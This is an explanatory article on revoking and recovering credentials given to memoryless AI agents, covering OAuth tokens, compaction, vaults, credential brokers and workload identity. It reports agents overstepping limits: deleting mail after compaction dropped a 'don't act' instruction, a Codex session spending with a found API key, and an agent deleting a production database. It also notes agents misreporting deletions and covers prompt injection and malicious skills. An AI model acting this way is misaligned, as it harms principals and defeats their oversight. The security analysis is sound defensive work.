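# Revoking and recovering credentials delegated to memoryless AI agents

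## What an agent holds, what it forgets, and what can be taken back

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending mail, running code, booking a room or moving money. To act for somebody, the agent needs a credential, which is anything a service accepts as proof that a caller may act. Passwords, API keys, access tokens and the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets are all credentials. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most principals eventually want their authority back, because the job is over, the credential has leaked, or the agent has done something alarming.

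People can take authority back from a human assistant partly by telling the assistant to stop using an account and return the key. This works poorly with many AI agents because they keep nothing from one session to the next. A session is one continuous run with a single conversation record. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before" in a blog post that VentureBeat covered in *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. A memoryless agent is one that begins each session knowing only what the surrounding software loads into it. It may have a working key but no record of who supplied it, what the principal forbade, or whether the principal has since withdrawn permission.

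### Passwords, keys and tokens

A password is a secret that an account holder shares with a service, and it normally opens the whole account. An API key does a similar job for programs. The service generates a long random string, and any program that sends it gets in. Organisations often give several agents the same key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. Sharing a key is convenient, but cancelling it cuts off every agent that uses it.

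A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The holder can prove possession of the private key without sending it. Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's private key can move the money in it, and usually no company can reset the key.

Tokens exist largely so that people don't have to give out their passwords. Suppose an agent reads its owner's calendar each morning and sends a list of the day's meetings. The crude way to set this up is to give the agent the account password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the drawbacks. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form, and gets far more access than it needs. The owner can cut it off only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses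 it.

OAuth, the standard that their draft revises, separates the parties instead. The calendar's owner is the "resource owner". The agent's software is the "client". The calendar service, which holds the data, is the "resource server". An authorization server, which often belongs to the same company as the calendar, issues tokens and can revoke them. The grant then goes like this:

1. The agent's software sends the owner to the authorization server with a request to read the calendar.
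2. The owner signs in there, so the agent never receives the password, and approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends back a temporary code.
4. The agent's software identifies itself to the authorization server and exchanges the code for an access token, often together with a refresh token.
5. The agent's software presents the access token with each request, and the calendar service checks the token before returning any events.

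The access token has a scope, which limits what it permits. If the scope is read-only, the calendar service will refuse to delete a meeting even if the agent asks it to. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy, so issuers keep their lifetimes short to limit the damage from a leak. When the access token expires, the client sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token. The refresh token usually lasts longer, and the client never sends it to the calendar service.

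The authorization server sets how long a refresh token lasts. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a server that keeps extending the token as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. An agent that reads the calendar every morning would meet that condition, so its access would never lapse by itself, even if the owner had stopped reading the lists long ago.

### Where the information sits

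*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory research, divides the memory of language models into the model's parameters, its context window, and external storage. Anyone who has to withdraw a credential needs to divide external storage further, because a conversation log, a notes file and a password vault behave differently when a session ends.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. Ordinary use does not change them, so a key pasted into a chat does not end up in the weights unless somebody later trains on that chat. Researchers are working on exceptions. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns finished sessions into a small add-on set of weights that carries their content forward. A password stored there could be hard to remove. Memory inside a model is often less transparent than memory in text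 and harder to edit safely, according to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026).

The context window is the text the model receives at each step: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its tool calls. It is finite and temporary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window enlarges working memory but provides no storage across sessions.

OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, rebuilds the context for each new turn from the transcript, the saved record of the conversation. One version of OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* describes the transcript as a file that the software only appends to, while another describes session state as stored in a database. Either way, a key that passed through the conversation is probably still in the transcript.

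Workspace files are notes and standing instructions saved on disk. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user writes CLAUDE.md, the model writes its own notes, and the software loads both at the start of every session. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's notes, so the model starts the session without seeing a warning further down.

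A secret store keeps credentials outside the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a vault that holds OAuth tokens and a separate program (a credential broker) that fetches them and makes the call for the agent, so neither the model nor the software running it handles the token.

| Where | Normal end of session | Compaction | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
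| Context window | Gone | A summary replaces the older part | Gone |
| Transcript | Usually stays on disk, but a new session does not load it | Usually stays, but the older messages no longer reach the model | Usually stays up to the last write, though the software may fail to load it |
| Workspace files | Stay, and the next session reloads some or all of them | Stay, though instructions read mid-session may drop out of context | Stay, without anything the agent had not yet written down |
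| Outside secret store | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The secret store is the only place in the table that is both designed to hold credentials and unchanged by all three events. The context window, which holds the principal's spoken instructions, loses at least some of its contents in each event.

A session can end without anyone deciding to end it. By default, OpenClaw starts a new session on the first message after 4 a.m., so an instruction given late in the evening may be gone by morning. An operator can also add a reset after a period of inactivity. A crash, however, does not have to erase what the agent has stored. In the design from *Scaling Managed Agents*, the log is kept outside the program that runs the model, so a replacement can fetch the log and continue from the last event. Claude Code saves its transcript continuously and can reopen it. But according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*,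 a session reopened after a compaction loads the summary and anything that came later, not the messages that were summarized.

### What compaction drops

Compaction is the replacement of older conversation with a summary when the context window fills. It deserves more suspicion than the other two events because the agent keeps working and the principal may not notice. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 sessions in which an agent was asked to look through an inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The researchers let each conversation grow past 100,000 tokens (word fragments), had the software compact it, and then sent a message such as "continue". No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, the agent deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.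 Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

Across a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such side constraints on average. That figure probably overstates the problem for a typical user, because the researchers planted a single instruction in a very long and often unrelated conversation, and most of the summarizing models were small. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that 81% of users' constraints in 44 real coding sessions survived the next compaction.

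Summaries lost 6.2% of the statements about what to build and 36.8% of the statements about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary picks out what it needs to continue the task, and it needs a prohibition only to continue correctly. An agent can also recover the goal by rereading its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Losses accumulate because each summary draws on the one before. In long software-building runs with three rules against cheating, the average summary had lost about one rule at the first compaction and about two by the tenth. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping an average of 0.51 of the three rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73. Newer models may well do better than either. But a rule like "never use this key for payments" is the kind of statement those summaries lost,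 even though the prompt contained an explicit instruction to preserve constraints.

### Lobstar Wilde

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the developer Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes the best-known case of an agent losing its memory while keeping access to its money. In February 2026, Pash ran an OpenClaw agent named Lobstar Wilde and gave it a wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account, several API keys and access to trading protocols. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and sent its wallet five percent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged in its replies.

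The session then broke because one tool call in the transcript had a name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected every request that included the transcript. Pash tried to compact the conversation, but that failed for the same reason, since writing a summary also requires a call to the model. As a safeguard, OpenClaw has the agent write important facts to disk in a silent turn when the context window is nearly full, but this window was not nearly full. Pash then started a new session.

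The files on disk survived, including the agent's persona, notes and list of tools, and the wallet still worked. The agent lost everything that existed only in the conversation, including the fact that the wallet already held 52 million tokens, which it had never written down. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old conversations, and it recovered the habit of giving tokens to beggars but not the state of the wallet. When a stranger asked for 4 SOL (about $320) to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens and checked its balance only afterward. It assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent everything.

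Pash put the loss at roughly $450,000, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* gives $441,000. Finance Magnates, in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, and the news site ForkLog both put it at about $250,000. Finance Magnates adds that the recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because few people were buying. It also gives a different cause, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but slipped three decimal places and sent 52,439,000. If that is right, the lost memory matters less. Pash had the logs and knew the software, so Pash's account of the crash is hard to doubt. The claim that the missing memory led to the mistaken transfer is Pash's interpretation of what the agent did, and it is plausible but less certain.

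On Pash's account, the crash wiped out the agent's history but left all its credentials live. The agent looked up the balance minutes before the transfer, but it lacked the history it needed to understand what the number meant. Nothing in the setup suspended the agent's credentials when it lost its history.

### Rotation, revocation and recovery

When someone pastes an API key into a conversation with an agent, the key enters the context window and the transcript. It may also be copied into a compaction summary, a notes file or the model provider's logs. Telling the agent to forget the key does not delete those copies. Starting a new session makes the agent forget, in a sense, but the key still works. Deleting the copies is worthwhile, but nobody can prove they are all gone, because any person or program that read the key could have saved it elsewhere.

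Programmers who accidentally publish passwords in their code face the same problem. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* advises them to revoke or replace the secret before trying to clean up. Copies may survive in other people's clones of the code, which the owner cannot reach, so GitHub tells users to consider the data compromised from the moment they upload it. Once the secret no longer grants access, GitHub adds, cleaning up may be unnecessary. Taking back a credential therefore means disabling or replacing it at the service that accepts it, which does not depend on what the agent remembers.

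Three different operations go by the name of taking access back, and people mix them up at some cost.

Revocation makes services stop accepting a credential before it expires. The calendar's owner does this by removing the agent on the provider's security page. The authorization server should then refuse the refresh token, but an access token already issued may keep working for a while.

**Rotation** replaces a credential with a new one while legitimate work continues. The calendar agent gets a new token, and tomorrow's list arrives as usual. Somebody still has to disable the old credential, and until then both credentials work.

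**Recovery** restores the principal's own access to an account, asset or secret that an agent holds. If the agent opened a web hosting account and made up the password itself, revoking the agent's access could lock everyone out of the account, so the principal should recover it first.

A wallet key fits the scheme badly because there is usually no issuer who can revoke it. Instead, the principal has to use the old key to move the contents to a wallet with a new key. None of the three operations would have returned Lobstar Wilde's tokens, because they only affect what a credential can do in the future, and the transfer had already gone through.

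### What follows from starting blank

A memoryless agent carries nothing over between sessions, so something has to supply the secret, or the ability to use it, in every session. This can help the principal, because whoever controls the supply can stop it or substitute a new key without the agent having to cooperate or even notice. But a stale configuration file will also keep supplying the old key long after everyone involved has agreed to stop using it.

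Restrictions that exist only as words can be lost overnight, in a compaction or in a crash. Writing them into a file that reloads is better, but Anthropic says Claude treats such files as context, not as enforced rules. For a firm block, it recommends a separate program that checks each action before it runs. Even settings that software enforces can change between sessions. Claude Code's permission modes, for example, set how freely the agent may act without asking. According to Anthropic, when a user picks an old session from the list at launch, it generally starts in the mode a new session would have, regardless of its previous mode. A read-only scope on the calendar token avoids these weaknesses because the calendar service enforces it independently of the agent's context window.

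The agent also cannot reliably report its own past actions. If a new session is asked whether the agent ever used a certain key, copied it, or deleted it as instructed, the model has only the surviving files and transcripts to work from. Its answer may be incomplete, as when Lobstar Wilde rebuilt its habits from such records but missed its balance. It may also give a confident answer with no evidence, and agents have reported deletions that never happened. The calendar's owner can check the provider's access log to see when the agent last read the calendar.

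## Keeping the secret out of the agent's reach

Where a principal keeps a secret largely determines how many copies of it will exist when it has to be revoked. The four common choices are to paste the secret into the conversation, leave it in a file or environment variable on the agent's computer, put it in a vault that the agent fetches it from, or give it to a credential broker that makes calls for the agent.

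When the calendar agent asks for the day's meetings, the access token travels in a header, a line of information sent with the web request. All four designs send the same request, but they differ in which program adds the token to the header, and therefore in where copies of the token can end up after a single call.

| Where the token sits | Context window and transcript | Summaries and memory files | Logs | Other copies |
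|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the conversation | Always | Often possible | The model provider's logs, the agent software's logs, error reports | Scripts the agent wrote, saved commands |
| File or environment variable | If the agent or a script prints it | If something prints it | If a script logs it | The file, its backups and clones, the memory of running programs |
| Fetched from a vault | If the model does the fetching, but not if a script does | If it entered the conversation | The vault records the fetch, and other logs may catch the token | The vault, the memory of the script |
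| Held by a broker | Only if the service sends it back unfiltered | Only if it entered the conversation | The broker's own logs, if it fails to strip the header | The broker's store and memory |

### Pasted into the conversation

When the owner pastes the token into the chat, the agent's software adds the message to the transcript and sends the transcript to the company that runs the model. The model writes a command containing the token, which puts a second copy of the token in the transcript. The software runs the command and adds the calendar service's reply. It then sends the whole transcript, including the token, back to the model, and does so again at every later step. After a compaction, the summary may well keep the token even if it drops the owner's instruction about how to use it.

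Copies of a key can end up in files where few people would think to look. Claude Code can save an approved command to a settings file so that it doesn't have to ask again, and any key in the command is saved with it. Developers sometimes publish that file along with their code. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files in public repositories. It found another 1,160 in the repositories' history, in a shared settings file and in stored chat transcripts.

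Error reports can also expose credentials. Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, saved the full web request after certain failures, including the header with a live token. Its export feature left out the obvious files, such as logs and transcripts, but included these reports. Foma (2026), a blogger who appears to be an AI agent, describes finding seven such reports in its own installation.

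Other copies are on computers the principal has never heard of. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, describes an attack that exploited old session records. Cursor makes coding tools and had shared records of agent sessions with Fireworks, a supplier that trains and runs models. An attacker obtained the key to the shared storage. The records were mostly from 2025, and a few still contained credentials, affecting fewer than 0.01% of customers. The attacker used those credentials to reach other services that Cursor used, then some of its source code and support emails. With another stolen credential, the attacker placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

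*Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a second incident at Fireworks, which exposed some conversations with Notion's AI. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos put decoy credentials into about two million prompts to popular AI services, and third parties used some of them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter summary of the work, adds that Dragos found signs of break-ins at providers and of marketplace companies reading customers' prompts without authorization.

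The owner of a pasted token therefore has to revoke it at the calendar service and should assume that somebody else has it. The owner also has to consider what the token could open. An attacker who used a stolen token to read an email account may have found more passwords there, and revoking the token doesn't disable those. Cursor rotated every exposed credential it could find and then, as a precaution, every credential in use across its internal systems. It also sent affected customers lists of keys to replace and asked the issuing services to revoke those keys.

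### In a file or an environment variable

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often keep these values in a plain text file called .env. The calendar agent can write a script that refers to the token by name. When the script runs, it reads the value and puts it into the header. If all goes well, the token never enters the conversation.

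But the agent can usually open the file too, and a configuration file is a natural place to look when something doesn't work. In a small test, Roleke planted realistic secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, sent to the companies running their models. When asked to look around the code and help with setup, the agents sent at least one secret from each project on every run. That request makes an agent likely to read configuration files, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens during other work, but it does show that nothing in the default setup stopped the agents from sending the secrets.

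An agent without memory may repeat a mistake the next day. *"I leaked secrets"* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it kept reading entire configuration files, leaking production passwords and HR tokens. The article attributes this to agents' lack of institutional memory, which is plausible. However, TechRadar tagged the article with the name of a NordLayer security product, which suggests that a vendor supplied the case, and no first-hand account seems to be public. The assistant's confession is also weak evidence.

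People also write keys directly into files that the agent loads on purpose. Radware's *The New .env* examined instruction files for coding agents in public repositories and found Google keys, payment keys and database passwords. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, so a check of only the usual documents would have missed it. Keys are also common in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 still worked.

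OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million exposed secrets in 2025, and that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of code written by human developers alone. Such counts depend on what the detector treats as a secret, and many of the keys may have been inactive.

An agent can misuse a key without leaking it. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), OpenAI forum user dev112 describes giving ten Codex sessions a large batch of images and videos to analyse, with instructions to keep working until the batch was complete. One session reached the user's subscription limit, then wrote scripts that called OpenAI's pay-per-use service with a key from the .env file in its working folder. By the user's account, the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million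 tokens in one day, costing roughly $453. They also used a Google key from the same file.

This is one user's account, but it is detailed and includes billing records and transcript excerpts. The user had forbidden the agent to use ChatGPT's website but had not thought to forbid the paid service. Codex's log showed none of the paid calls because the agent had launched separate programs that made them. The user found out from the billing page. The month's bill reached $812.47 despite a $600 monthly spending limit.

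The scripts could read the file themselves, so keeping the key out of the conversation would not have helped here. The user stopped the processes, disabled the keys in the file, checked for other copies in the code and rotated the keys. Changing the file alone would not have been enough, because a running program keeps the value it has already read. The user's production app also used the Google key, so revoking it without a replacement would have interrupted the app.

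The same pattern caused much more damage in April 2026, when an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and volume-level backups of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to GitGuardian. The agent used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task.

### Skills that print secrets

Add-ons can put a secret into the conversation even if the model never opens the file that holds it. One kind of add-on is a skill, a package of written instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. Many agent programs run skills directly on the user's computer, where the scripts can read the same files and variables as the agent.

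*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156. The researchers ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated environment, using fake credentials with a unique marker for each skill to trace leaks. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in the material it processed. Three reviewers then checked whether each of the 1,427 skills that had done something suspicious had declared, and needed, its use of the credential. They found 520 leaking skills, or 3.1% of the sample, and judged 83 of them malicious and the other 437 careless.

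Printed or logged output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems (73.5%) in the careless skills. Typically, a developer adds a line that prints a token while testing the code and forgets to remove it. In an ordinary program, the token would appear on the user's screen, but agent software captures what a script prints and passes it to the model, so the token ends up in the context window and usually in the transcript. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token.

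The study also found that 466 of the 520 leaking skills (89.6%) exposed a credential while running, without needing special privileges. It describes this as 89.6% of leaked credentials being immediately exploitable, but the figure counts skills, and the credentials in the tests were fakes. The severity varies a lot. In 394 skills the credential appeared in printed output, and an attacker would still have to get access to the conversation or trick the agent into repeating it. In 68 skills the code sent credentials straight to an attacker.

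The true share of leaking skills may be higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth and could lose track of a secret once a script copied it to another variable. The share may also differ in other marketplaces. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognizable credentials from printed output before the model sees it. That would protect the user's tokens but not keys that a developer had written into the skill itself. When developers deleted such keys from 107 repositories, the keys remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of the code, so the developers still had to revoke the keys.

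### Fetched from a vault

A vault stores secrets encrypted and releases them to programs that prove their identity. The calendar agent's software identifies itself to the vault and requests the token. The vault checks that this agent is allowed to have it, records the request and returns the token. The agent then uses the token to call the calendar service.

How exposed the token is depends heavily on which part of the agent fetches it. If the model fetches it through a tool, the token enters the context window as text and can spread just as if the owner had pasted it. If a script fetches the token and uses it immediately, the token may exist only in the script's memory for a few seconds. But the model often writes the script, so it can write one that prints the token.

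The agent's software also needs a way to identify itself to the vault. Storing a vault password in a .env file would recreate the problem, and this one password might open every secret the agent can fetch. Workload identity avoids the password by identifying software from evidence of what it is and where it is running. Otsuka and colleagues note that HashiCorp's Vault has supported one such system natively since version 1.21.

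A vault helps with revocation mainly by recording which sessions fetched the token. The owner can also change one setting to stop future sessions from getting it. A session that already has a copy keeps it, so the owner must still revoke the token at the calendar service. The vault's log doesn't show what happens after the fetch, such as whether the agent wrote the token to a notes file.

### Held by a credential broker

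A broker keeps the token and makes the call itself. For the calendar agent, a full version would work like this:

1. The owner stores the token with the broker, along with the calendar service's address and a name such as "calendar-main".
2. The model asks to read today's events using "calendar-main". This name is an opaque handle. The broker can look up the token from it, but the calendar service would not accept it, so a stranger who finds it in a transcript cannot use it there.
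3. The broker checks the request against its policy. It looks at which agent is asking, which address the request is for and what the request would do. It can allow the agent to read events and refuse to delete them.
4. The broker adds the token to the header and sends the request. This happens outside both the model and the environment where the model's code runs.
5. The broker checks the response for secrets, removes any it finds and returns the list of meetings. It logs the handle and the decision but leaves out the token.

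The check in step 5 is easy to overlook. Some services return credentials in their responses, for example when a request creates a new API key. A filter that checks only for the token it was configured with would pass the new key to the model.

The owner stops the agent by disabling the handle. The broker then refuses the agent's next call, whatever the agent remembers. A call already in progress may still finish, and the agent keeps any calendar data it has already received. The token remains valid at the calendar service, so if it was ever stored or sent outside the broker, such as in an old .env file or a colleague's message, the owner also needs to revoke it at the service.

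### Testing the boundary

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, analyse how secrets spread through agent systems and test a broker of this kind. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker. Their analysis follows a secret through five stages:

- somebody introduces it
- the system copies it into histories, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages
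- an attack or an ordinary mistake triggers its disclosure or misuse
- the secret authorizes some harmful action
- it goes on working outside the agent.

They argue that a broker can prevent most copying of the secret by keeping it out of everything the model can see. The broker does much less to prevent harmful actions, since an agent can make a destructive call without holding the secret.

The researchers ran the tests on September 27, 2026, from inside the environment where Corvic runs code for its agents. The code had a handle for GitHub in one experiment and for FRED, an economic data service, in the other. The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance. They also included a call that should succeed, because otherwise a system with no internet connection could pass every test for leaks.

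All 16 probes gave the expected result. The call to GitHub worked even though the code supplied no credential. The researchers found no secrets in the 20 environment variables or in 12 files where programs often keep credentials. Three echo services, which reply with whatever they receive, returned no credential. OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of authentication, so the broker had not attached the GitHub credential to it. Two addresses from which cloud computers can often obtain credentials did not respond.

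The call to FRED failed because FRED requires its key in the web address, but the broker was configured to send it in a header. Nothing leaked, but the handle did not work. This failure does not count against the 16 out of 16 because the researchers scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it leaked.

Sixteen probes by a product's makers are decent evidence that the basic mechanism works, but poor evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker. The researchers did not test redirects, where a service sends the caller to another address, or a destination that had turned hostile. They also did not verify how the broker encrypts stored tokens or whether its logs are complete. They recommend the detailed policy checks and the removal of secrets from logs, but did not test either. They did not run the broker with a model under attack, and suggest that doing so with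 an established test would be the most valuable next step.

### When the agent decides where a password goes

An agent that uses a pasted password, a readable file or a vault may have to judge whether a login page is genuine. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgment in seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). The researchers gave the models account details for 15 fictional services. Each fake login page had one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled address, an unencrypted connection or a certificate warning, and was paired with a genuine page. The researchers counted a leak only when the agent submitted account information, regardless of what it said about the page.

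In 512 scenarios, a user gave the agent a link and asked it to log in. The share of fake pages on which a model leaked information ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another 256 scenarios, the agent was sorting an inbox, and nobody had asked it to log in anywhere. In these, every model leaked less often but left more genuine tasks undone. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of genuine tasks on which it submitted nothing rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

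A third set of scenarios tested whether an agent could avoid a fake link and still do what the user needed by logging in at the real address. Ahmed and colleagues call this "recovery", but they don't mean a principal regaining an account. The correct address, or enough information to work it out, was in the agent's records or an earlier email. Across 672 usable cases, success rates ranged from 0% for Opus 4.8, which never leaked information, to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini, which leaked information in 10.4% of cases and left 61.9% unfinished.

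Giving the models the official address and telling them to compare it helped in most cases. It cut GPT-5-mini's leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4% when the user had asked for a login. But the models often compared only the name in the address and missed that the connection was unencrypted. In one set of results, Opus 4.8 leaked information on 90.6% of unencrypted pages but only 9.4% of pages with a misspelled address. An unencrypted page at the correct address is less dangerous than a thief's website because somebody still has to intercept the traffic. The overall leak rates therefore mix risks of different sizes. The services were also simulated, and several of the models were small, so the strongest current agents may do better.

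CredLeakBench did not include a broker. A broker that sends the bank password only to the bank's real address, over an encrypted connection, would keep it from a fake site even if the model did not spot the fake. The agent could still be fooled into typing in other personal information, such as an identity number that the owner had put in its notes.

### What a broker leaves unsolved

Brokers stop an agent from copying a secret but not from misusing it. Had the PocketOS agent used a broker that permitted deletions, it would have deleted the database just as fast. Kenney and colleagues used their judgment to rate the priority of each danger on a 25-point scale. In their ratings, a broker lowers the danger of a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but that of an over-privileged connection only from 20 to 15. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads,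 falls from 25 to 12.

The other designs do less to limit misuse. A user who pastes a token can only tell the agent how to use it, and the instruction may not survive the session. With files, the user can at least run the agent in a folder without valuable keys, as dev112 recommends after the $453 day. A vault can refuse to hand over a key, but it can't control what the agent does with a key it has fetched. A broker can check every call that goes through it, so it can block deletions or hold a payment until a person approves it. Somebody has to write those rules and foresee which calls are dangerous. The agent must also have no way around the broker, such as a forgotten key in a .env file.

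A broker is also an attractive target because it gathers many secrets in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024 it disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets stored on its Spaces platform, and it advised affected users to rotate their credentials. The disclosure does not show that the intruder took or used all of those credentials. A vault has the same weakness, but a broker is safer than a vault against an attacker who controls only the agent. Such an attacker can make whatever calls the broker permits until someone disables the handle, but cannot take the tokens and use them elsewhere.

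Scattering secrets across many computers does not protect them very well either. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines infected in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack and found 33,185 different secrets on them, nearly five per machine. Of these machines, 59% were automated systems for building and testing software rather than people's laptops. The attackers did not need to break into a central store or manipulate an AI agent to get the secrets.

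Central storage also makes some defences easier. If all legitimate calls come from the broker, the principal can restrict each token to the broker's network address, where the service supports this, which makes a stolen copy much less useful. Cursor added such restrictions across its suppliers after its break-in. A large organisation can run separate brokers for separate teams so that one break-in does not expose everything, though it then has more systems to maintain. If the broker's operator has recorded the owner, permissions and replacement procedure for every credential, those records provide a list to work through after a theft, which nobody has for keys that people pasted into chats a year ago.

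## Giving the agent its own identity and recording who delegated what

To cut off one agent, the principal must be able to tell its calls apart from everyone else's. Suppose a calendar's owner copies the access token from their calendar app into the agent's settings. When a meeting disappears, the calendar service's log shows that the owner deleted it. Because the app and the agent share a token, the owner can't tell from the log whether the agent did it, and can't cancel the agent's access without also signing out of the app.

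Services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards. Fisher and Galluzzo write in *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, that handing personal and work credentials to agents has quickly become common. Agents that operate a browser inside the user's signed-in session are even harder to tell apart from the user, because they click the same buttons and never request a token of their own.

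### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the internet standard for trading one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an agent impersonates its principal, it has the principal's rights within some context, and the service cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both parties.

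A read-only impersonation token that expires in ten minutes limits the damage an agent can do, but if it names only the owner, the log will still record the agent's actions as the owner's.

An ordinary OAuth grant only partly supports delegation. The authorization server gives the agent's software its own client ID, so the owner can usually remove that client and stay signed in elsewhere. But a client ID often identifies a product rather than a particular agent. If three of the owner's agents share one, removing it cuts off all three. The ID may also not be traceable to anyone accountable. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has relied on a method that lets any program register itself as a client, and South points out that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

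### How software without a password proves what it is

Workload identity, which can let an agent into a vault without a stored password, can also prove the agent's identity to other services. The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). In a typical setup, the calendar agent would get its identity like this:

1. An administrator registers the name "calendar-agent" with a description of the software entitled to use it, such as which program it is, which system account it runs under and which group of servers it runs on.
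2. The agent's software starts and asks an identity service for a credential. It sends no password.
3. The identity service asks the operating system or cloud platform which program made the request. Gathering and checking this evidence is called attestation.
4. If the evidence matches the registration, the agent's software receives a short-lived credential in the name "calendar-agent", together with a new key pair.
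5. Before the credential expires, the software asks for another, and the identity service repeats the check.

None of this depends on what the model remembers, because the evidence of the agent's identity comes from the platform. An attacker who plants instructions in the agent's inbox therefore can't make the identity service accept the calendar agent as the payroll agent. If the administrator deletes the registration, the next renewal fails, although the current credential may keep working until it expires.

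*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, recommends this approach for AI agents generally. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs an identity. The draft requires every credential to expire and forbids giving the language model access to any credential. It calls fixed API keys an "antipattern", partly because a key doesn't identify who is using it.

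### What attestation does not prove

Attestation can show that the expected program is running in the expected place, but not that the program will behave well. An agent that has just read a malicious email is still the same program on the same server, so it gets the same credential as before. Lobstar Wilde would probably have passed an attestation check after its crash, because it had lost its history but its software and machine had not changed.

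The check may not cover the model either. Many agents send their text to a model on another company's computers, so examining the agent's software reveals little about which model answers. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) lets an agent state its model's name when it signs in, but warns that this is only the agent's own claim. An operator can swap the model without invalidating the agent's credentials, so if a principal approved an agent because a particular model had tested well, the identity system won't alert anyone when a weaker model replaces it.

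Attestation also works best inside one organisation. South notes that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure where the software runs. An outside calendar company can't inspect the owner's servers, so it has to trust whoever can inspect them.

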